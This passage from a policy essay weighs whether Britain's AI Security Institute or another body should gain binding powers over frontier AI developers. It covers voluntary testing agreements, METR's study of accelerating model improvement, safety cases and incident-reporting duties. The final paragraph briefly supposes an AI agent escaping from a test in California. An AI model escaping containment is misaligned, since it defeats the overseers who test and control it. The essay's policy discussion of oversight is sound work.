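Labour promised such powers before it took office. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the party's manifesto commitment to binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and argues that AISI should become the regulator. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, confirmed to The Times that the voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory, as Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reports. The agreements were still voluntary in November 2026.

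Critics can point to both cases above. After Zero Energy, the NCSC asked organisations to defend themselves better. After the letter, Burnham asked other governments for an agreement. He also asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible", but they faced no penalty if they weren't. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there, because the companies were unlikely to disclose information voluntarily.

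The case for government access to company data is strongest for unreleased models. METR studied AI research at Anthropic and found that, as of October 2026, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics objected to how much Anthropic had removed from the public version of the study. Others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities, which could explain the faster improvement without any help from AI systems doing research. If a government could demand the full data, its experts could investigate these objections, even if they had to report to ministers in private.

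The opposing argument is that AISI learns more as a research partner than it would as an inspector. If its researchers could fine a company, the company's lawyers would want to check every answer, and engineers might stop mentioning problems nobody had asked about. Testing could also slow down, since legal demands usually involve notice periods and appeals. A company might supply only what the law required and withhold the version of its model without safeguards, which is often the most informative one.

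Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks praised the October plans but raised a separate economic objection, warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Britain has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller, and a developer would lose little by delaying a launch there.

The argument about trust is a convincing reason not to make AISI itself a regulator, but a less convincing reason to have no powers at all, because another body could hold them. Cyber security already works roughly this way in Britain, where the NCSC gives technical advice and sector regulators enforce the rules. Under a similar arrangement, a company could speak openly to AISI's researchers while a regulator dealt with refusals and late reports. But companies would soon stop confiding in AISI if its notes regularly reached the regulator, so the two would have to be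 kept separate in practice.

The experts who wrote in 2024 proposed another way to reduce the burden on testers. They wanted governments to make risk assessments mandatory, with enforceable consequences, and to require developers to show that their systems would not cause harm. A developer would write a *safety case*, a structured argument like those aviation companies use, and officials would look for weaknesses in it. This makes sense when the developer has most of the data, but someone would still need enough access to tell whether the argument left out inconvenient results. AISI has also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. Developers might therefore be unable to write an honest safety case for those systems, and the law would in effect forbid them.

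Ministers have so far chosen a narrower step, the October amendments on incidents and near misses. Their effect will depend on whom they cover. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the government would have to decide which organisations must report and what counts as "frontier". If the duty applies only to British hospitals, energy companies and other essential services, officials will learn about attacks on those organisations but not about an agent that escaped from a test in California. Extending the duty to developers would help, but officials would still learn of incidents only after they happened. To learn about a dangerous capability beforehand, Britain would need information about models that companies use only internally, mostly in another country. No British regulator could easily enforce a demand for that information without help from Washington.
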